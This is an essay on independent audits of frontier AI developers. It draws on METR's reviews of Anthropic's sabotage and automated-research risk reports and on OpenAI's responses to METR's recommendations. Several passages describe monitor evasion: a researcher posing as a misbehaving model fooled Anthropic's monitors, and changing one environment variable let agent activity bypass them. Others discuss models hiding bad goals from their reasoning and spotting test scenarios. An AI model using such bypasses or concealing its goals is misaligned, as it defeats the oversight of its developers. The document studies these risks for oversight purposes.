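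The March theft illustrates one of GovAI's arguments for embedded work. Remote assessors need credentials that work over the internet, and thieves can use those credentials from anywhere. If assessors instead work on company devices in company offices, the developer can give them more access while controlling more of the risk. But the developer then also controls the assessors' devices and perhaps their notes, and GovAI warns that too much of this control could undermine the assessment's independence.

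AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers assessors' independence, access and methods, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped develop the standard and has described how it applies the main provisions. It asks to test models close to the versions customers will use, as well as versions without safety filters or safety training. If the access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. Developers may pay for some assessments, but no funding can depend on the results.

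SecureBio also protects its tests from the developers. It keeps some tasks entirely private, withholds solutions and scoring details for others, and bars companies from training on any of them. This matters for repeated assessments because a model trained on the test will score higher whether or not its underlying ability has changed.

SecureBio describes AEF-1 as mainly a standard for testing models. Its provisions on funding and control of the analysis can carry over to company assessments, but an assessor also needs terms for interviews, internal documents and live systems. Because this account is SecureBio's own, it is stronger evidence of what SecureBio has committed to than that it always complies.

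Even an assessor that takes no fee can depend on the companies it examines. METR, for example, also uses developers' models for free in its research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew access would affect more than a single assessment. GovAI proposes that assessors disclose such ties, rotate the staff assigned to each company, and have staff wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. It would not exclude everyone with past connections to a frontier developer, because too few people have the necessary expertise.

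Legal protection covers the assessor's staff for work that might otherwise get them sued, such as trying to break a company's safeguards. GovAI proposes a safe harbour, a written promise that the developer will not take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The agreement should also preserve any right to report wrongdoing to the authorities. The scope is hard to define because assessors will avoid the unexpected problems they were brought in to find if it is too narrow, and neither side will know what the promise covers if it is too vague.

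### Which of the developers' concerns remain

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern, and other industries already handle much of it. In patent cases, for example, outside experts may read a company's source code on the company's own secured computers, with every inspection logged and no copies leaving the room. Frontier developers could use similar arrangements and keep assessors physically away from unrelated work. Developers could also share random samples of training environments, since GovAI reports that such data is sensitive mainly in bulk.

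These measures protect files better than ideas. An assessor who spends weeks with a company's engineers will learn how they solve problems and will keep that knowledge after leaving. GovAI replies that an assessor bound by a waiting period could be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. This is persuasive for an assessor who works with only one company, but an assessor of the whole industry visits several competitors in turn. Using a separate team for each company can reduce the risk but can't eliminate it, because at least a few people must see evidence from every company to write the industry report.

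Legal exposure is harder to fix, because a private contract can't overrule a court. If an assessor writes down that a safeguard failed, a court may be able to order someone to hand over the document. GovAI gives the example of Capital One, which a US federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. The contract can require the assessor to warn the developer about such an order, if the law allows it, and to seek confidential treatment.

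GovAI accepts that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because an assessment that could never produce damaging evidence would provide little assurance. That seems right, but while participation is voluntary, a company that agrees to be assessed takes on a risk that its competitors can avoid by refusing. This creates an unfair incentive to refuse, which no access agreement between one assessor and one developer can correct.

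Assessments also take staff time, though this is easier to manage. A standard contract and a single contact person would reduce the work, and much of the remaining setup is similar to setting up a new employee. Some of the evidence may also help a developer meet its legal duties, such as California's requirement to send the state summaries of risks from internal use. Later rounds should take less time because the parties can reuse their agreements and the assessor already knows the systems.

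GovAI expects assessments to be a relatively heavier burden for assessors than for developers, because few organisations are qualified to do this work and they need the same staff for pre-release tests and research. An assessor would need more people with these skills to check the questionnaire answers at all four companies as directly as METR checked part of Anthropic's monitoring.

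## The company-specific report and its recommendations

The most important readers of a private company report are the engineers who can fix a safeguard and the managers who decide whether the fix is worth delaying other work. They know their systems better than the assessor does, so advice such as "improve monitoring" gives them little to act on and is easy for them to dispute.

### What an entry needs

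A usable report consists of separate entries that someone at the company can act on. Each entry needs a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, the evidence for it, the assessor's confidence in it, the evidence the assessor lacked, a recommendation, and a test of whether the company has met it. The following entry is invented, including the company and all the numbers.

| Part | Invented example |
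|---|---|
| Claim | In March, internal agents could start cloud jobs that no monitor examined. |
| Evidence | The assessor compared two weeks of the cluster's job records with the monitor's records. Of 9,500 agent jobs, 380 (4%) did not appear in the monitor's records. An engineer explained that jobs started through an older scheduling tool bypass the monitor. |
| Confidence | High that the gap existed. Low on whether any agent misused it. |
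| Missing evidence | The company deletes job logs after seven days, so the assessor could not read most of the 380. The assessor did not examine the company's second cluster. |
| Recommendation | Connect the older tool to the monitor, or retire it. High urgency. The head of infrastructure should reply by 30 April. If there is a good reason to keep the tool as it is, the reply should give the reason and propose another way to cover these jobs. |
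| Test of completion | In a new two-week comparison, at least 99.9% of agent jobs appear in the monitor's records. Ten harmless test jobs started through the older tool all appear there too. |

The entry gives two levels of confidence because the evidence establishes that the gap exists but shows almost nothing about its consequences. The claim is dated so that an assessor who returns in the autumn can repeat the comparison.

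Claims about safeguards also need to specify who might defeat them. In METR's March 2026 test of Anthropic's monitors, a METR researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR noted that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and it concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. An engineer would need both findings to judge how urgent the repair was.

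It is easy to write a recommendation without a test for whether it has been completed. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. Anyone with the figures can check whether that has happened. METR also recommended "red-teaming" several of Anthropic's review processes, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. This was sensible advice, but either an afternoon or six months of work could count as following it.

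### Two reviews of sabotage risk

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest public equivalent to the pilot's company reports. They are narrower, because Anthropic makes the claims and METR only judges them, but they include findings, recommendations and some of the company's responses. In the first three reviews, METR rated each major claim on whether Anthropic had given adequate information, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether METR agreed. It also graded its individual objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection raises real doubt about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion, while a critical one would probably change that conclusion.

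The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, appeared in October 2025. It assessed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of autonomously taking harmful actions that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and its evidence that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an internal threshold for autonomy. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad goals without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

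METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had completed only one interview before publication.

One question on the checklist was about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning poor evidence of what it will do. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR would probably have missed this if it had accepted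 the first answer.

Anthropic's other revisions also reduced the number of objections. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

The second review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR the five passages missing from the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but was uncertain about one of the four main claims supporting it, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios, and found little convincing evidence about the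 limits of the model's abilities because Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic revised its report within a week of receiving METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR published reviews of both versions and advised readers to use the review of Anthropic's original report (METR, 2026).

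The two reviews also show that some of METR's advice had not yet worked. In October, METR recommended better ways to find the upper limit of a model's abilities and tests of whether models can tell an evaluation from real use. Its two main objections in the March review concerned the same problems. Anthropic may not have had time to act on the advice, since its next report came less than four months after the October review.

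In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed the conditions on which its conclusion depended, including that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. The 2026 report left this condition out. METR objected to the omission and did not withdraw the objection after Anthropic's revision. A reviewer who had not read the 2025 report could easily have missed the change.

### The May 2026 review

METR's third review, published on 8 May 2026, was the most critical of the first three. Anthropic had claimed in February that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and used AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, the argument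 depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR also used material from its March review.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely (less than a 50% chance), so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was almost zero. METR also thought the wording might influence the answers, since the question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

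At first, three of the 16 employees said that a replacement within three months was likely, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

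METR had written in March that all five changed their answers to negative ones, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR later revisited the survey with more information and corrected both its own account and Anthropic's.

METR also objected to the structure of the argument. AI could greatly accelerate AI research without automating all of it, for example if models did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. So even conclusive evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher would not have ruled out the danger. Anthropic had also not explained why automation would become dangerous in AI research before fields such as biology or cybersecurity, although METR thought this was likely.

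METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this conclusion on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. When a company reports on internal use of an unreleased model, there is no record of public use to make up for a weak argument. An assessor might then have to tell the company that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

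METR graded none of its objections in May as "critical", although it found that Anthropic's argument did not support its conclusion. METR's grades depend on whether an objection changes its view of the conclusion, and because of the outside evidence, that view did not change. METR said that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information, and graded some objections as critical if the answers were inadequate. A manager who looked only for critical issues would have found none and might have put the review aside. Company reports should therefore rate separately how likely a conclusion is to be true and how well the company has supported it.

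METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and two versions of the review on 27 April. The original version covered Anthropic's report as it then stood, and the updated version took account of the revisions METR expected Anthropic to make.

The update dropped two objections that METR expected Anthropic to address. Anthropic would say that one employee had never directly answered the question, and would restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements to tools and software but the report had omitted. These easy changes would make the report more accurate, but they would not make the survey a better measure of what Opus 4.6 could do. In both versions, METR judged the evidence inadequate.

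METR published the two reviews together and recommended the original. If it had published only the update, readers would have learned that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it would have been much less clear that this was only because METR expected a correction. The update also described changes Anthropic was planning, and METR promised another review if the published revision differed in important ways. A company report should also keep the original finding and distinguish planned fixes from completed ones.

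METR mostly recommended ways to get better evidence next time: surveying more people, using neutral wording, offering an answer such as "less than 1%", and tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently Anthropic's training methods use computing power.

### The second look, in autumn 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed new versions of two familiar arguments. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post on the 186-page document, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's review of the section on this risk, dated 20 October, was the one that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In a heading apparently about this review, thezvi's newsletter piece *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes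 the verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

METR's review of 5 November revisited automated research using much more internal data. METR raised the possibility that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but still considered the catastrophic risk low. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

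The evidence had improved a great deal since the survey of 16 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, recounts that Anthropic supplied historical data on algorithmic efficiency, among much else, for METR's separate investigation of research acceleration, published the same day. METR had suggested in May that Anthropic track this kind of measure, but that may not have been why it did. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

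McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions about acceleration matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that within weeks Anthropic would announce new safety and security measures and publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk). The policy provides for a risk report every three to six months. The next one is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027 and should show which of the autumn's criticisms Anthropic has acted on.

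Anthropic's risk ratings are hard to compare over time. rud.is describes the August rating for automated research as staying at "low", though with less conviction. But METR's May review quotes Anthropic's February report as calling the risk "low for the time being" and also gives the conclusion as "very low". The rating stayed the same if February's was "low", but rose if it was "very low". A company report can avoid this ambiguity by defining each rating and using the same definitions in the next round.

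### Why early recommendations are tentative

There is no agreed standard for how many agent runs a developer must monitor, or how good the evidence must be before the developer can call a risk very low. METR still described its review process as a pilot in May 2026. Its advice to monitor nearly all Claude Code use is reasonable, but METR could not cite an accepted requirement that monitoring 10% failed to meet.

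The assessor also sees only part of the company, so a recommendation can be wrong for reasons that only the company knows. During the 2025 review, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own examples of bad behaviour. After talking to Anthropic's researchers, it decided that the test would probably reveal little, because the examples did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. Without that conversation, METR might well have recommended the test in its report, and Anthropic's engineers would have had good reason to take the rest of the report less seriously.

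Similar conversations led METR to withdraw three objections during the March review. In one case, METR wanted Anthropic to publish a score from a test in which the model was supposed to misbehave so rarely that nobody would notice. Anthropic had said only that it had failed to bring out the model's full ability and did not trust the results. It then told METR privately that the score was low, and METR dropped the objection.

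Private explanations can also make an assessor more worried. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the model, but slightly increased its expectation that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

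Company staff should see draft recommendations before the assessor finalizes them. The assessor should also record each recommendation it withdraws and why, because it often cannot verify the company's explanation. In the 2025 review, for example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into training Opus 4 than earlier models.

A busy manager may treat a tentative recommendation as optional. Most safety work competes with something more urgent, and advice is easy to postpone when its author seems unsure. If the report is private, nobody outside the company would see this happen. But if an assessor removes all the uncertainty from its wording, engineers who find one confident recommendation to be wrong will trust the others less.

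The best compromise is for the assessor to suggest a remedy tentatively but insist that the company respond to the problem. The assessor in the invented example might be wrong that the company should retire its scheduling tool. But 4% of the jobs bypassed the monitor, and the company should have to fix that, propose another solution or explain by a fixed date why it accepts the risk. The assessor can then judge the explanation, and the next assessor can check whether it still holds.

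### OpenAI's answers to 17 recommendations

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, is a good public example of tracking advice. Before release, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether an attacker could bring it up to the company's "High" risk level for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, marking six of them as high-urgency.

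OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI also listed both groups in the card it published with the model. METR then checked its high-urgency recommendations against OpenAI's published paper on the experiments, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

One recommendation concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA might determine whether a model counted as High risk, and advised OpenAI to train the dangerous version on more material similar to the test. OpenAI added biology procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. METR could cite the page of the paper that described the new data, so readers can see both why METR gave the advice and how OpenAI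 responded.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR classed one high-urgency item as only partially addressed. In that item, METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the High level. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk, but did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. A tracker that recorded only OpenAI's count would not show this disagreement.

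By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six high-urgency recommendations and three of the other eleven. The high-urgency label may have influenced OpenAI, or METR may have applied it to changes that OpenAI already considered important. In either case, the overall adoption rate of about half is much less informative than the separate figures.

An assessor should not expect the same success with recommendations about a whole company. OpenAI had limited the review to improvements in testing that it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It also had a deadline, because it was about to release a model whose weights it could not take back. Many findings about internal monitoring or permissions would take longer to fix and would not be tied to a release, so the assessor has to set the deadline.

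The gpt-oss review also suggests which labels a tracker needs. OpenAI's answers fit under "implemented", "partially addressed" and "rejected, with reasons", and the May review of Anthropic shows that a tracker also needs "planned". The company should give its own status for each item, and the assessor should record separately whether it agrees with that status and what evidence it has seen.

### When a company does not act

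The first recipient of a finding should be an executive with the authority and budget to fix the problem, because a safety researcher may agree with the finding but be unable to make another team change its systems. The assessor also needs to know in advance who will receive the finding if the executive's response is inadequate. METR's advice on gpt-oss went to both OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders on such risks.

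If the executive misses a deadline on a high-urgency finding, or rejects it without a convincing reason, the assessor should be able to go to the board or another body that oversees management. This matters most when the repair would delay a launch, since the executive may have a strong interest in the launch going ahead. The board needs only the finding, the executive's reply and a short explanation of why the assessor still disagrees.

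Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy gives the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors, a say over major advances in capability, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An assessor could send unresolved findings to the same three parties. But thezvi also points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so an assessor who relies on this route should have it written into the access agreement.

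Government is the last resort for an ordinary disagreement, but an assessor may have to go there first if the law requires a report or people are in immediate danger. An assessor can also inform lawmakers without handing over a company's confidential report. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, did this in September 2026, when he gave the US Senate written testimony about the attack on Hugging Face and patterns in agent incidents across the industry. A government may also demand the confidential material. thezvi has endorsed Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to obtain the full version of METR's acceleration report.

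Some findings can't wait for the final report. rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. An assessor who discovers such a gap in the second week of a round should tell the responsible executive the same day and put it in the report later.

Escalation is awkward for an assessor who works by invitation, because the executive it complains about may help decide whether to invite it back. The assessor and the company can reduce this problem by agreeing before work begins on what triggers escalation. For example, they could agree that a high-urgency finding goes to the board if it hasn't received an adequate reply after 30 days. The assessor then doesn't have to decide whether a particular disagreement is worth risking the relationship, and the executive knows from the start what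 will happen if nobody replies.

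## What may be published: disclosure and redaction

An assessor can escalate a finding to the company's board without the public hearing about it. To publish findings, however, the assessor and the company have to agree on who may remove what from the public report, and on what grounds, because most of the evidence belongs to the company. One number from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how this can work.

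### The route of one number

In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The commentator Markus Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. It put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The difference matters because Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a factor of 2.

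METR read both the private and public versions. From the private figures, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story on KSL, quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

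Anthropic had the right to remove the private figures from METR's review before publication. Its agreement with METR let it redact any non-public information without showing that publishing a particular fact would do harm. METR could object but could not overrule the company. METR also had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

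Anthropic evidently allowed METR to publish the comparison. If Anthropic had redacted its private estimate and the 1.97, METR could still have published its view that the public report understated the acceleration, with a warning that the evidence was hidden. Readers would have known that important information was missing, but not whether the private estimate was 1.9 or 5. Redaction can make a small discrepancy look like a scandal, so companies have some reason to redact sparingly.

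### Control of facts and control of conclusions

A company that checks a draft for errors and secrets approves only the facts in it. If the company can also change the assessor's conclusions or stop the report, readers have much less reason to treat the report as independent.

METR has mostly kept control of its conclusions. According to GovAI, all four companies in the pilot gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. In a November statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". METR also reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. One exception was the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether.

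The two kinds of control are hard to separate when a conclusion is precise. If an assessor publishes the conclusion that a company's training methods have become three times as efficient in a year, it also reveals something competitors would like to know. KSL reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration. Some redactions were difficult to describe clearly without giving away what Anthropic had asked METR to hide. An assessor in this position can publish vague conclusions more freely than precise ones, but vague conclusions are less useful to readers.

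A company could also weaken an unwelcome conclusion by removing only the evidence that supports it. To prevent this, GovAI recommends that the assessor keep editorial control and that the developer have a limited time to point out errors and request redactions on narrow grounds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits for evaluators embedded in the company. A developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

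These limits are narrower than "any non-public information", but perhaps not by much, because nearly everything an assessor learns about how a frontier developer trains its models is commercially sensitive. McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one of his reasons for the November redactions, so Amodei's list might have allowed all of them. The ban on removing unfavourable findings is hard to enforce if the company alone decides which material is sensitive. The assessor has seen the redacted passage, so it should at least be free to tell readers whether it accepts the company's reason for removing it.

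Some facts should be exempt from company redaction from the start. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, so readers were sure to learn what kind of investigation it was. In November, Anthropic redacted a detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR published a summary instead, which thezvi quotes at length.

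Readers also need to know where material has been left out. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a forum comment: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given the company. He said none of them had affected METR's conclusions. A short list like this takes little effort and should be in the report itself. The pilot's industry report was less exact. METR disclosed that some supporting context was missing but did not mark each omission.

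### How much to publish

GovAI distinguishes four levels of public disclosure. At the lowest, the public doesn't learn that a review took place. The company still receives the findings and can act on them, and a developer worried about lawsuits or leaks might agree to a review only on these terms. In the August case, this level of disclosure would have left the public with only Anthropic's own statement, "not yet by a factor of 2".

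At the next level, the assessor announces which company it reviewed, when and for what purpose, but publishes no findings. This could be worse than announcing nothing, because readers may mistake the company's participation for the assessor's approval. If METR had announced only that it had reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research, many people would have assumed that the section had passed.

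A summary report adds the main findings, the access the assessor received, the limitations and the recommendations. From a summary, readers would have learned that METR thought Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, but not by how much. GovAI suggests that a standard rating system could make summaries easier to compare across companies and over time, if the assessments are similar enough. Because space is so limited, the assessor and the company may disagree about what to include. A company might want to leave out a near-miss because it did no harm, even though it revealed a serious weakness.

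A detailed report also sets out the methods, evidence and reasoning, so readers can see the 1.97 and decide whether "less than two" was misleading. It takes longer to prepare and gives the two sides more to argue about.

It may also expose weaknesses. In March 2026, METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, which it later made public. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, and changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the machine they run on) could relabel an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitors entirely. Other developers can use the published description to check their own systems for the same mistake, but until a company has fixed such a flaw, a description also shows how to exploit it.

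GovAI recommends detailed reports at least every quarter and a public reply from the developer, listing the recommendations it will adopt and explaining why it rejects any important ones. I would be wary of relying on the label "detailed", though, because enough redaction can reduce the central parts of such a report to a summary.

### METR's test of five redactions

In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR could compare the public version with the original. It judged Anthropic's redactions by the same four criteria it had used in its 2025 review.

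| Criterion | Question | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four and public safety for one. |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons accurate? | Broadly yes. One of the four passages contained no intellectual property, but Anthropic accurately described it as commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". |
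| Balance | Do the redactions fairly weigh the company's interests against the public's? | Yes. Publishing the passages would have cost Anthropic something without greatly improving public understanding of the risk. Anthropic could have released some information from one passage at little cost. |
| Materiality | Do the redactions bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions. |

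The third and fourth criteria are the most useful to readers. A company can have an excellent reason to keep a fact secret even when the conclusion depends on it, so readers need to know both why the fact is missing and how much it matters.

The test applies only to material that was in the original report. Anthropic also gave METR information in private correspondence that appeared in neither version, and METR did not review whether each omission was appropriate. For example, Anthropic had run an automated scan for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Anthropic staff had done a basic check of these and found them no more worrying than the rest, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. The public learned of the failure because METR included it in its review.

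A company can avoid awkward redactions by writing a report that never mentions the sensitive evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), it had no specific redactions to comment on, even though the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of faster research. Assessors should judge important omissions by the same criteria as redactions, but they can do so only for the omissions they know about.

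### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The redactions mattered far more in METR's investigation of research acceleration, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much AI had contributed to any acceleration, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

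Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously and held about 15 interviews on a broad, agreed range of subjects that excluded particularly sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on the results.

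Those two researchers probably saved METR months, but much of the evidence came through very few people as a result. According to The Indian Express, METR acknowledged that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic had denied a small number of its requests for data. So Anthropic decided what METR could see and then what it could publish.

In the main public measurement, benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. At the central estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year, with a range from 18 months to almost three years.

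METR's overall judgement allowed for more uncertainty than this interval. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This caution makes sense because a confidence interval does not cover every reasonable way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned blog post, gives METR's estimate with all developers' models included as 1.4, and its range across alternative analytical choices as 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

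The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The evidence for a sustained acceleration therefore relies on models that outsiders can't test.

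Infobae lists further caveats. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later rate look more impressive. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this figure very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It gave very little weight to employees' reports of a 12-fold productivity gain, partly because a 12-fold gain in individual productivity does not make the whole company 12 times as fast.

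METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This was perhaps the most important finding, but METR said it was not confident about it because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

#### What the redactions hid

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks. The public version opens with a notice about the redactions and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can see the overall conclusions and the benchmark estimate, but they have to trust METR's judgement about whether the acceleration will continue, and METR was unsure of that judgement.

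thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but it isn't a safe assumption. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about what it meant. Other experts would be most useful with exactly this kind of evidence, because they might read it differently.

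Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and worsen the risks METR worried about.

This is a serious argument. If rapid progress is the danger, a report that helps every developer go faster could do more harm than good. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. By the criteria METR used in March, Anthropic's stated reason is credible, but the redactions are highly material, so the balance is much harder to judge than it was for the five passages in the sabotage report.

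A second assessor could reduce the public's dependence on the first by reading the full version under the same confidentiality terms and publishing only whether it agrees. The agreement could also require the company to reconsider each redaction after six or twelve months, since a training method that competitors have discovered themselves no longer needs protection. McCandlish said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of its decision, so it may yet publish some of the material.

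### If a company can withdraw

A company that can withdraw from an assessment after seeing the draft can remove all the findings about itself. Suppose six developers join an assessment and the assessor finds serious gaps in monitoring at two of them. Both leave before publication, and the terms forbid the assessor from mentioning their withdrawal. The public report then covers four companies with good monitoring. Every statement in it may be true, but readers will think monitoring across the industry is much better than the assessor found it to be.

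Letting companies withdraw unannounced does harm even if none of them leave, because readers who know the rule can't tell whether a report covers every company that took part or only those that liked their results. If all six companies stayed to the end, those with nothing to hide would still lose some of the credit for taking part.

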